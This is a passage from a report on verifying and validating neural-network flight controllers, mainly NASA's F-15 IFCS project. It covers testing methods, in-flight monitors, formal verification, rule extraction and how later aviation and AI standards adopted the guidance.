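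For buffered learning, the researchers instead attached a "validity index" to each of the network's outputs. Yan Liu, who led the simulator study, found in a dissertation that the index identified regions where the network fitted poorly because data were sparse or learning was inadequate. The index is closer to what a controller needs because it applies to the specific value the controller is about to use.

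Gupta, Guenther and colleagues developed a similar measure at NASA for the second-generation F-15 controller, which used a different type of network. Their tool calculates a confidence interval, a range around the network's output that widens as the output becomes less certain. In a simulated canard failure at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75, the interval was narrow at first, widened sharply after the failure and narrowed again as the pilot's inputs gave the network data to learn from.

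They also measured how the learning affected the aircraft's flight. The network noticeably reduced the unwanted pitching after some canard failures, but made essentially no difference after failures at the other end of the range they tested. Because a network can converge without improving how the aircraft flies, a convergence monitor cannot replace tests of how it flies.

### How often the alarm would be false

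A monitor that triggers too easily would make the controller discard good corrections, and crews would learn to ignore it. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Mladenovski reports a false-alarm rate. They could not have calculated a meaningful one because they did not set a threshold at which a monitor's output or a confidence value would count as an alarm.

The tests also included too little normal flight to show that false alarms would be rare. Mladenovski's two runs without a failure cover 200 monitored frames each, twenty seconds in total. Even if an alarm had been defined and had never gone off, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as three in twenty seconds, or 540 an hour, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one an hour would take at least three hours of flight without a false alarm, including the turbulence, hard manoeuvres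 and sensor noise most likely to cause one.

Yerramalla went further and presented ROC curves for the stability monitors. These show how many real disturbances a detector catches at each setting and how many false alarms it raises. Engineers need this information to choose a threshold. The dissertation also offers a way to use the size of a disturbance to predict how many learning cycles the network will need to become stable again. A checker could compare that prediction with the time limit for learning in the requirements and treat a network that exceeded the limit as having failed to converge.

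## Reviewing the network after training

Once training has converged, reviewers can test the network, first alone and then as part of the aircraft. The 2002 Dryden and Ames report describes the detailed tests. The guidebook by Pullum and colleagues has sections on testing, rule extraction, operation and maintenance.

### Confirming that the weights are unchanged

The most direct check on a pre-trained network is to read the weights back from the flight computer and compare each one with its value in the file from the last training run. Comparing only the totals would miss an error where the loading program swaps two weights, which changes what the network computes but not the total. Reviewers should repeat the comparison after a test flight to confirm that the weights stayed fixed during operation.

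The flight computer may store numbers with fewer digits than the training computer, so the weights on the two may not match exactly. Mackall and colleagues therefore also want a new implementation of an existing network to match earlier ones. Reviewers can give both versions the same inputs and compare the outputs. They should agree beforehand on the largest acceptable difference and keep it far below the network's 15 per cent error limit, because the difference counts towards that limit.

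### Comparing outputs with reference values

Reviewers next compare the outputs with the correct values in the training and test data, and with the valid range for each derivative. The range check is quick, but clipping can hide out-of-range outputs by replacing any value above the permitted maximum with that maximum.

Suppose a derivative's allowed range is 0.004 to 0.012, its correct value in one flight condition is 0.006, and the network calculates 0.020. Clipping reduces the output to 0.012, which passes the range check although it is twice the correct value. Mackall and colleagues ask reviewers to test clipped points and the points around them. It would also help to record the outputs before clipping and count how often clipping occurs.

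Limits on inputs can cause trouble too. In his appendix to the report, Schumann warns that a system could be dangerous in Death Valley if it rejects altitudes below sea level. Some angles also need a special test, because a formula that divides by a cosine is undefined at 90 degrees.

### Testing between the training points

A network can match every reference value and still be wrong between them. Suppose the correct output is always zero and the network computes

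y = 0.2 sin(πx)

The sine is zero whenever x is a whole number, so the network is exact there. If engineers trained and tested it only at the whole numbers from 0 to 10, they would find no error. But at x = 0.5 the output is 0.2, and the error is just as large halfway between any two neighboring test points.

Tests at the midpoints would find this error immediately. Random tests would probably find it too, because the error exceeds 0.1 over two thirds of the range. The chance that five random tests would all miss those parts is about 1 in 243. Most of the F-15's sample test rows lay midway between training points, so they were well placed to detect a wave like this. Both methods could still miss a narrow spike.

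The sensitivity analysis that Mackall and colleagues recommend for the training data also works on the finished network. In the example, the correct slope is zero everywhere, but the network's slope at whole numbers is 0.63 or −0.63, so checking the slope reveals the error even where the output is exact. If the network computed 0.2 sin²(πx) instead, both the output and the slope would be correct at whole numbers. The analysis would still reveal the error because it includes how fast the slope changes, which would be about 3.9 there instead of zero.

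Schumann explains how to calculate a network's slope directly from its weights. For one input and one hidden layer of hyperbolic tangent nodes, it is

slope = Σ vⱼ (1 − tanh²(sⱼ)) wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight from the input to node j, sⱼ is the node's weighted sum and vⱼ is the weight from the node to the output. Schumann trained a network with two inputs and eight hidden nodes on 656 evenly spaced points. They came from a surface with two gentle areas and a steep step between them, as might occur near the speed of sound. The network's slope was low in the gentle areas and high at the step, where Schumann strongly advises a close analysis.

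Reviewers can use fewer tests where the slope is low, because one correct output there is evidence for a wide range of nearby inputs, but they need many tests where the slope is steep. This assumes that the slope does not rise sharply between tested points. An upper bound on the slope removes the need for that assumption. Because 1 − tanh² is never more than 1, the slope can never exceed the sum of the absolute values of the products vⱼwⱼ.

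In the sine example, the error cannot change by more than about 0.63 per unit of x. If the error is zero at two tests a distance h apart, it can be at most 0.63 × h/2 between them. Tests no more than 0.16 apart would therefore keep the error to about 0.05. When the correct output also varies, the calculation must include its slope. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists a similar analysis among the tools for assuring aviation networks. Like any dense testing, the method suits networks with few inputs.

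### What 3,000 passed tests can show

Reviewers who cannot test densely enough for a guarantee can estimate a failure rate instead. If the network fails a randomly chosen test with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After 3,000 passes, the 95 per cent confidence limit is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

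The failure rate is therefore below about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of passes, so a limit of one in a million requires three million passes.

This limit holds only for conditions drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 tests were near the speed of sound. The limit for that region alone is 3/300, or 1 per cent, so an aircraft that spent most of its time there could fail far more often than the overall limit. If none of the tests involved a damaged aircraft, the tests give no limit for damaged aircraft.

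The tests must also be independent. A simulator that produces twenty readings a second generates 3,000 in two and a half minutes, but neighbouring readings are almost identical. Counting separate manoeuvres would give a better estimate of the number of independent tests.

Even a failure rate of 0.1 per cent may be too high. The F-15's pre-trained network ran about 40 times a second, so one failure in 1,000 calculations would mean a failure every 25 seconds on average.

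### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification proves something about every input in a range instead of testing a sample. One common method computes with ranges rather than single values throughout the network. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 0.1 and its weight is 3. The weighted sum lies between 0 and 0.3, so the hyperbolic tangent of that sum lies between 0 and about 0.291. If the output weight is 2, the output cannot exceed 0.583 for any input in the range.

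With many nodes, the calculated ranges become too wide, partly because a simple calculation ignores that the nodes share the same inputs. The program then splits the input range into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each one. It ends by proving the rule, finding an input that breaks it, or running out of time.

Cofer describes two useful results from checking a Boeing collision avoidance network with a verification tool. The tool confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

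*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) analyses neural networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each network has five inputs and 300 nodes in six layers of 50, which gives about 13,000 weights if every node connects to all those in the next layer. The property it checks is that a network must not choose "clear of conflict" (no manoeuvre is necessary) as its best advice in a defined set of encounters.

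The 2026 method calculates a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the networks break this rule, but does not prove that they always obey it. Unlike the limit from 3,000 tests, these bounds do not have a 5 per cent risk of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. Both approaches depend on how likely each input is, so a wrong assumption about the encounters an aircraft will have would undermine either result.

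Proofs can also take a long time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest that uses 45 ACAS Xu networks and ten properties as one of its benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some attempts never finished. The 2025 contest allowed 116 seconds for each attempt.

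The difficulty of formal verification depends on the property being checked as well as the size of the network, so the practical limit of a few thousand nodes given in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) is too simple. The 2026 contest included an image network with 138 million parameters, and some of its properties allowed only a single pixel to change.

The F-15's small networks would be much easier to verify than those of ACAS Xu. The winning tool in 2026 supports the hyperbolic tangent, and engineers could express the 15 per cent error limit as a property to prove for each part of the aerodynamic database. The 2002 reviewers could only test points and measure slopes. But a proof against the database would not reveal a wrong value in it.

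A proof also does not remove the need to compare implementations. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. An output very close to a limit can therefore pass on one computer and fail on another.

### Inspecting what the network has learned

Rule extraction turns a trained network into if-then statements that a person can read. *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (Darrah, Taylor and Skias, 2004) presents a method for the F-15's online network. The method groups the training readings by their nearest node, then records the smallest and largest value of each input and output in the group. One rule covers speeds from Mach 0.739 to 0.774 and altitudes from 20,271 to 21,234 feet, with narrow ranges for angle of attack and sideslip. For those conditions, it gives one pitching derivative a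 range of 0.346 to 0.409. A reviewer can compare these ranges with the requirements and look for abrupt changes between neighbouring rules. For example, a node that wrongly started at zero could produce a rule that extends outside the flight envelope.

Visualisation was meant to help reviewers who knew little about neural networks. The methods volume edited by Taylor has a chapter on it, and Mackall and colleagues recommend inspecting graphs of the DCS network's output. Plots of the nodes before and after a failure can show where the network has adapted, and a surface plotted against two inputs can reveal a spike that an average error would hide. But a network with five inputs has ten pairs of inputs to plot, and each plot has to hold the other three inputs fixed. Trying every combination of ten values for those three would take 1,000 plots per pair, or 10,000 in total. Reviewers can therefore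 use plots to investigate a suspicious region, but can't rely on them to find every such region.

The readable rules did not match the network closely enough to serve as evidence that it was safe. Darrah and colleagues tested them on a standard set of measurements from 150 iris flowers, and the rules agreed with the network in 82 per cent of cases. The researchers had not yet settled how to measure the rules' accuracy on the flight data.

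The three sample flight rules also leave gaps. For example, none applies at Mach 0.7739 and 20,268 feet, where the network would still return the value of its nearest node. The rules are still useful for review. Two of the four outputs are exactly zero in all three rules, so a reviewer could ask whether those derivatives needed no correction or the network had failed to learn one.

West Virginia researchers later produced exact rules that agreed with a DCS network 100 per cent of the time. Elsarrar (2019), in *Rule Extraction and Insertion*, concedes that people cannot easily understand them. Exact rules could support a computer-checked proof, but a person would gain little from reading them instead of the weights. Readable rules can differ substantially from the network. In Elsarrar's tests of such rules on forest fire data, with the best pair of inputs, the network was right in 82 per cent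 of cases and the rules in 66 per cent. *Rule Extraction to Understand Changes in an Adaptive System* still describes a practical tool for V&V as a goal.

### Testing the network inside the whole system

In flight, the network's output affects the controller, which moves the aircraft and so changes the network's next inputs. A small error can grow around this loop even if the network passed every test when it was tested alone. The F-15 specification therefore required acceptable flying qualities and adequate gain and phase margins. These margins measure how much stronger or later the controller's response can become before the aircraft starts to oscillate.

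The specification's input-error tests covered all eight inputs, with errors of up to 0.04 in Mach number, 500 feet in altitude and 4 degrees in the position of each control surface. Changing one input at a time takes 120 runs for each of the two flight conditions. Testing every combination would take about 3.7 billion runs, so reviewers have to choose combinations of errors that are likely to occur together. For instance, an air pressure fault can make both speed and altitude wrong.

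Engineers also simulated sensors with the largest errors their tolerances allowed. Only one sensor measured sideslip, so there was no second reading to compare. Angle of attack and air pressure each had two sensors, so a disagreement would reveal a fault but not which sensor was faulty.

Some problems appear only on more realistic equipment. Mackall and colleagues use a simulator with the real flight computers to check timing and interfaces. A ground rig with real actuators and wiring adds sensor noise and some of the interactions with the aircraft's structure. Under the heaviest load, the system must finish its calculations on time or degrade gracefully. Pilots then evaluate how the aircraft handles in normal flight, after failures and while switching between control modes.

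### Reviewing changes after the network enters service

Pullum and colleagues follow IEEE 1012, which requires reviewers to evaluate new constraints, proposed changes and operating procedures during operation. During maintenance, reviewers also investigate anomalies and repeat the checks that a change affects. For a neural network, they have to decide whether the change invalidates the relationship the network learned or only alters the surrounding software and equipment.

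The table applies this distinction to a pre-trained network like the F-15's.

| Change | Retraining | Review to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New processor or mathematical library | No | Weights, reference outputs, timing and system tests |
| New controller gains | Only if the network's error limit becomes stricter | Error limit, hazard analysis and system tests |
| Less accurate sensor | Usually not | Input errors, sensor failures and system tests |
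| Correction to the training data | Yes, for each affected network | Data checks, all tests of those networks and system tests |
| New external fuel tanks that alter the airflow | Yes | Requirements, hazard analysis, data and all later tests |

A wider flight envelope does not always require retraining. Mackall and colleagues report that engineers trained and tested the F-15 network over a larger envelope than it operated in. Extending flights within that larger envelope could therefore have required only new system tests. But the record of which networks had reduced coverage was missing, so extending flights without retraining would have been risky.

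Retraining, even for a small correction, requires much more review. Pullum later applied the principle "change anything, change everything" to systems with AI. The 3,000 earlier passes no longer count for a retrained network. Because the F-15 controller is divided into small networks, engineers can retrain one while the others keep their weights and individual test results. They still have to restart the system tests, because the controller uses all the networks together.

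Reviewers also have to decide what happens to an online-learning network's learned state between flights. If DCS learned a correction for a jammed aileron and mechanics then repaired the aileron, the old correction would make the controller's model of the healthy aircraft wrong until the network learned again. Darrah and colleagues suggested that the F-15 team investigate whether to retain earlier learning after a failure. Maintenance instructions would need to specify when to keep the learned state and when to restore the approved starting state. Keeping the learned state would mean reviewing a different network before the next flight.

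## How usable the guidance was and who adopted it

### What kept the F-15 safe

The F-15 is the only aircraft known to have gone through many of the checks in the guidance, and most of that work was done on the ground. The Fairmont institute analysed the first-generation networks, West Virginia University tested the in-flight monitors in a simulator, and Darrah and Taylor helped extract rules from the DCS network. The monitors still lacked an alarm threshold, and the readable rules did not match the network closely enough to serve as safety evidence.

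NASA engineers relied on limits around the second-generation network instead of proof that it had learned correctly. Burken and Larson (2009), in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, explain that the main flight control software ran on four channels, but the network ran on a separate computer with only one. Because the aircraft could not compare that computer's signal with a second copy, the engineers assumed that the signal might jump to its extreme value at any time.

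They then had to show that the aircraft would survive such a jump. A sudden change could not exceed 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways, and no manoeuvre could use more than 80 per cent of the structural load limit. Two monitors ran in the main flight computers 80 times a second. One modelled the loads at 40 places on the structure and disconnected the network if any load exceeded its design limit. The other, called the floating limiter, restricted how much and how fast the network's commands could change.

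Commands can change freely inside the limiter's window. A command that pushes against the edge moves the window slowly and starts a counter. If the counter runs out, or the command reaches an outer limit, the aircraft fades back to its conventional controller over one second.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the window runs from −1 to 1, its edge can move by 0.5 per second, and the counter allows three seconds. If damage calls for a command of 2, the network can deliver 1 immediately and the full 2 after two seconds. If a fault sends the command to 4, the controller receives 1 at first and 2.5 after three seconds, when the counter runs out and turns the network off. The limiter works without information about which command was right, but it delays good corrections as well as bad ones.

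Burken and Larson list V&V steps that follow from this design. Engineers tested the response to out-of-range inputs, fault detection, the switch back to the conventional controller, both monitors and the data link's timing. None of the listed steps checks whether the network learned the right correction. The project had also tried to prove stability with Lyapunov methods, but Burken and Larson describe the attempt as inconclusive.

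The floating limiter disconnected the network 14 times. Some of the commands that triggered it may have been wrong, and others may have been good corrections that changed too quickly. The total includes both kinds, so it is evidence that the limiter operated but does not measure how well the network learned.

This approach suited a research aircraft because the engineers only simulated the failures, so the conventional controller still had an intact F-15 to fly when it took over. That controller might be unable to cope with real damage, which is why the network was developed. Using the network on a damaged aircraft would require evidence that its learning was sound, and the guidance was meant to provide ways to get that evidence.

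The F-15 also cannot serve as an independent test of the guidance, because the guidance team used IFCS documents to decide which tasks to add. Those tasks would naturally suit the project they came from. Burken and Larson did not mention the guidebook in their April 2009 presentation, more than two years after the date on it.

### Reviews, costs and other projects

No independent review of the guidebook is known. Martha Wetherholt praised it, but she worked for NASA, which had paid for the work, and she probably wrote her praise before anyone outside the original team could have tried the finished guidance on a project. Her opinion can't replace a trial, although her job gave her a good basis for judging whether the tasks looked workable.

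There is no known figure for the cost of the checks. Managers would have found it hard to estimate, because each round of retraining means repeating tests and nobody knows in advance how many rounds a network will need. The guidebook may still have saved work for teams that already followed IEEE 1012 by giving them a starting list. Measuring the saving would require comparing two similar projects, one with the guidebook and one without.

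A fuel gauge nearly counts as a second project. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) describes work by Goodrich and Barron Associates on a network that converts sensor signals into the amount of fuel in an aircraft's tanks. Because the tanks had awkward shapes and the sensors responded nonlinearly, engineers normally stored the relationship in a large table, which needed far more memory than the network.

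The developers checked the network against separate verification data while they trained it. They also worked out limits on how sharply its output could bend between known points, and fixed the weights before use. All three steps resemble tasks in the guidance. But the papers that Wilkinson and colleagues cite for this work date from May 2002, before the Fairmont institute produced its first guidance report. The engineers had arrived at similar checks on their own, so a resemblance in a later document doesn't prove that the guidance influenced it.

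The guidebook could also have been used without any public record. A reviewer at the Fairmont facility might have used one of its checklists on a mission and reported the findings only to that mission's managers. This is plausible because the facility commissioned the work, but no published case confirms it.

### What researchers for the FAA took from it

The report by Wilkinson and colleagues is the clearest evidence that people outside the original team read the guidance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the work behind the report. NASA's Langley Research Center carried out the first phase, and the aerospace company Honeywell carried out the second. The report's bibliography includes the Fairmont institute's 2005 guidance report, Taylor's methods volume and the 2003 survey, but not the 2007 guidebook.

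Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2005 report for definitions of basic terms such as neuron, topology, learning and training, but they base their recommendations on DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance on airborne software, and ARP4754A, which covers the development of aircraft and their systems. They did not consider whether a project should adopt the IEEE 1012 tasks, because their assignment was to find out how far existing aviation rules could apply to adaptive software.

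They set out five safety objectives for an adaptive flight controller:

- Engineers establish during development that its learning is stable and converges.
- Monitors check stability and convergence again during flight.
- The adaptive part controls the aircraft only when appropriate.
- Switching it on or off does not cause a dangerous jolt.
- It does not learn from noise, or drift away from a good solution when the data contain nothing useful.

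Several of their techniques match those used on the F-15, including a gradual switch between controllers, limits on what the system may learn and a measure of confidence in the network. Their bibliography also lists papers on the F-15 by NASA engineers, so they could have learned of these techniques there rather than from the guidance.

The main difference is the role of testing. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that testing alone cannot certify an adaptive system, because it could learn too many different states. They want engineers to write limits on learning into the system's requirements, then use mathematical models and formal proofs to show that the system stays within them, with tests supporting the proofs. The guidance also includes analysis, but it starts from a standard list of V&V tasks, whereas their approach starts from a safety case, a structured argument that the aircraft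 is safe, with evidence for each claim.

They name two techniques that nobody had yet developed. The first would sort everything a network might learn into a manageable number of classes, so that engineers could test one member of each. For example, if a network learns five corrections and engineers divide each into ten ranges, there are 100,000 classes. A computer could test that many, but the engineers would still have to show that every state in a class behaves like the one they tested. The second technique would measure how much of the possible learning the tests had covered.

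Both gaps concern online learning, the hardest part of the original problem. Wilkinson and colleagues had the 2005 report and still described the techniques as unknown, which suggests that the 2005 report had not supplied them. Their own report is research, and a notice at the front states that it is not FAA policy, so its recommendations did not bind anyone.

Pullum, the guidebook's lead author, gives it more credit in an article for a reference work on systems engineering. She writes that many of the techniques and lessons in the guidebook, the methods volume and a 2010 collection on neural networks in high-assurance systems remain relevant. She is assessing her own book, so her view needs outside support, but she also concedes that deep learning has brought unsolved problems.

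### Later editions of IEEE 1012

The guidebook supplemented the 1998 edition of its parent standard, although IEEE had published the 2004 edition on 8 June 2005, about eighteen months before the date on the guidebook. This mattered little at first because the changes were minor and a reader could easily match most of the tasks between the two editions.

The 2012 edition extended the standard from software to whole systems and hardware. The next edition (IEEE, 2017) kept that scope and added "hardware" to the title. The wider scope made the guidebook less useful as a cross-reference, because readers now have to find where each task from the 1998 edition has gone before adding the guidebook's advice on neural networks.

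The revisions also added no obvious replacement for the guidebook. IEEE lists closing annexes in the 2012 edition on hazard analysis, integrity levels and repeated copies of a system, among other topics, but none on neural networks.

IEEE authorised work on the current edition of the standard in May 2018, approved the text in November 2024 and published it on 22 August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). The catalogue entry lists adaptive systems, artificial intelligence and machine learning among its keywords (IEEE, 2025), so the intended readers now include people who check neural networks. But neither the keywords nor the other public descriptions of the 309-page standard show whether it cites the guidebook or contains similar checks.

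IEEE-USA, IEEE's American policy arm, has meanwhile promoted the parent standard, IEEE 1012, in debates about regulation. Jeanna Matthews, vice chair of IEEE-USA's AI policy committee, co-wrote its *Practical Strategies for Regulation and Risk Management from the IEEE1012 Standard* (2023). Her involvement suggests that people concerned with AI still see value in the standard. It does not show that they use the supplement, because the standard's method of matching the amount of checking to the possible harm applies to any kind of software.

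### NASA's rules and the European space handbook

NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), which covers IV&V and other software assurance, would be the natural place for any requirement that NASA projects use the guidance. Its reference list includes IEEE 1012, a handbook on complex electronics and a guidebook on software safety, but not the work by Pullum and colleagues.

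Even if the guidance had been on that list, projects would not have had to follow it, because NASA describes the reference documents as possible sources of clarification, not as part of the standard. IEEE 1012 is optional here for the same reason. The standard's requirements are general. For example, a project manager must define acceptance criteria for the software, and assurance staff must confirm that the criteria exist and assess them. For a neural network, someone would still have to decide whether the criteria should limit the average error, the largest error or both.

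The standard's definition of software lists automatically generated code, open-source components and many other kinds of software, but not trained networks or their weights. The definition is broad enough to include them, and the F-15 network would count as safety-critical because it affected the control of the aircraft. But a team that read the definition narrowly could still review the code thoroughly and treat the weights as mere data.

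In 2020, NASA moved much of the standard's explanatory text into an electronic handbook, which project teams also use for judging acceptance criteria. Technical advice on neural networks would fit better in that handbook than in a list of requirements. The guidebook's absence from the standard strongly suggests that the standard does not require it, but is only weak evidence about whether NASA's engineers read it.

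European space engineers wrote their own guidance from different sources. The European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations develop common standards through ECSS, which published its *Machine learning handbook* in 2024. The handbook starts from the same difficulty as the researchers in Fairmont did, that existing software rules suit programs with predictable behaviour but not programs that learn. It advises projects to apply those rules as far as possible and then add guidelines for the data, training and testing. It also discusses when to use a data-driven method at all, much as the guidebook has a section on choosing a network.

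Their reference list contains neither the guidebook nor IEEE 1012. Age alone does not explain the omissions, because the list includes a 1991 paper on a railway safety system and a 2003 paper on autonomous spacecraft. The authors drew heavily on the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and on a French-led white paper about machine learning in certified systems. They state that other space agencies, like the European one, had no finalised AI standards and left each project to set its own. Seventeen years after the guidebook went on sale, they evidently did not regard it as a NASA standard.

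In the European handbook's "safety cage," a separate part of the system monitors for states that could lead to disaster and intervenes before the aircraft or spacecraft reaches them. The F-15 had similar protection, but the idea could have come from several sources, including that railway system, so the resemblance does not point to the F-15 in particular.

The European authors also give a number where older advice often left the threshold to the reader. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, they suggest an F1 score above 0.9 as very good and below 0.8 as a reason to reject it, while warning that the right level depends on the application. The score combines precision, P, which is the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, R, which is the share of real events that the network detects:

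F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A fault detector with no false alarms and a recall of 0.82 would score just over 0.9 but miss 18 of every 100 faults, which could be unacceptable on a spacecraft. A checker would need separate limits for missed faults and false alarms.

Demonstrating very low failure rates is another problem that remains from the 1990s and 2000s. The European authors cite a typical aviation target of less than one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours. By the rule that applied to the 3,000 passed tests, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate this at 95 per cent confidence. The methods volume stated that there was no risk guidance for neural networks. The handbook still lists assessing probabilities among the main challenges, and it excludes software whose failure could kill people.

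### Current standards compared

Several newer standards use the guidance's basic method of adding AI tasks to an existing life cycle. The closest example is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), which covers data engineering and continuous validation and is related to the two general standards for system and software life cycles. IEEE (2025) refers readers of IEEE 1012 to the same two standards for descriptions of life-cycle processes. Given this shared background, the guidance and the ISO/IEC standard could easily resemble each other without either having influenced the other.

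ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, released in November 2025, covers robustness, poor data and concept drift, in which the relationship a network learned no longer matches the world. New external fuel tanks on the F-15 would have caused this kind of drift. ISO/IEC (2025) has also drafted a part on verification and validation. Its catalogue entry lists safety standards for cars, railways and industrial equipment among the related standards, but not IEEE 1012.

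In aviation, EASA asks for complete and representative training data. The joint machine-learning standard from the American body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE was still a draft when Cofer outlined it in 2023. Both deal with topics that the guidance had covered earlier, but they are meant for regulators and manufacturers who do not organise their work around IEEE 1012.

SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) covers V&V during development. It is an information report with no mandatory requirements, so carmakers do not have to follow it, just as aircraft makers did not have to follow the guidebook.

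The table compares these documents with the guidance. "Unclear" means that the public description does not give enough information to tell. Catalogue entries rarely list everything a standard cites.

| Document | Force | Names the guidance | Tasks in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Research, not FAA policy | Yes, the 2005 report and the methods volume | Convergence, in-flight monitors, limits on learning |
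| Pullum | Reference article | Yes, both books | Data validation, testing, formal verification |
| IEEE 1012-2024 | Voluntary unless a contract or rule adopts it | Unclear | V&V across the life cycle, by integrity level |
| NASA | Required for NASA software | Not in its reference list | Acceptance criteria, hazard analysis, IV&V |
| ECSS | Guidelines | Not in its reference list | Choice of method, data, training, testing, failure analysis |
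| EASA | Regulator's expectations | Unclear | Complete and representative data |
| SAE/EUROCAE draft, as of 2023 | Draft | Unclear | Training to a performance target |
| ISO/IEC life-cycle standard | Voluntary | Unclear | Data preparation, validation during use |
| SAE International | Information only | Unclear | V&V during development |

The strongest entries in the table are the two that name the guidance, but neither is legally or contractually binding. No entry shows a regulator recommending the guidance or a standard requiring it.

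NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, the US standards institute's outline for a standard on testing, verification and validation, puts specific methods in an appendix, partly because some are still immature. The Fairmont researchers faced the same difficulty when they tried to turn experimental techniques into routine tasks.

### Why so few projects took it up

Price is probably a minor reason. A company that wanted to use the guidance needed both the book and IEEE 1012, the standard it supplemented, and the 2024 edition of the standard alone costs $211. That could put off a student or a small firm, but it is trivial compared with the cost of certifying an aircraft. The researchers working for the FAA also had the institute's 2005 report, so they did not need to buy the book to learn what the guidance contained.

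The choice of case study narrowed the audience more. The F-15's networks learned in flight, so the guidance had to address the hardest V&V problems, but in 2016 Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that civil aviation had not used adaptive systems. An engineer with a fixed network could have skipped the material on learning in flight and still applied the advice on training data, network structure and testing, so the choice of case study can explain only part of the low uptake.

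Certification through other standards is a stronger explanation. A manufacturer does the checks that its regulator or customer will accept, and additional work under IEEE 1012 costs money and may not bring approval any closer. Wilkinson and colleagues, for example, knew the institute's work but compared their example system with the objectives of DO-178C, because aircraft software had to meet them. The car industry's equivalent is ISO 26262. *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review of V&V for machine learning by Borg, Englund and colleagues, lists that standard as a keyword.

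This explanation is less convincing for NASA, which has an IV&V programme and still lists IEEE 1012 among its references. NASA was the most likely place for the guidance to become routine. Few missions in the years after 2007 may have used neural networks to control anything critical, which would have given the agency little reason to write special rules. Reviewers may also have used parts of the guidance informally. It isn't possible to tell from the published standards which of these happened.

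Deep learning then changed the kind of network that most engineers needed to check. Engineers had reference values for the 44 numerical outputs of the F-15's pre-trained network. Pullum cites a survey in which engineers named the lack of such reference answers as one of the main difficulties with machine learning. For example, when a network looks for safe landing sites in photographs, experts may disagree about the right answer for some scenes. Pullum also points out that slight changes to an input can radically change the output, and that there is still no agreed best way to measure test coverage.

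These problems made parts of the guidance look dated, but they came too late to explain its early reception. Deep learning spread widely only in the 2010s, several years after the book went on sale. A new edition of a guidebook already in use could have added chapters on larger networks.

Nobody seems to have been responsible for producing a new edition of the guidebook. The author notes in Pullum, Taylor and Darrah list Pullum at the aerospace company Lockheed Martin and Taylor in a doctoral programme, and Darrah was by then at the foundation in Fairmont. IEEE has a working group for its standard and has issued three new editions of it since the guidebook appeared. The guidebook had no comparable group, and Pullum still cites the 2007 edition.
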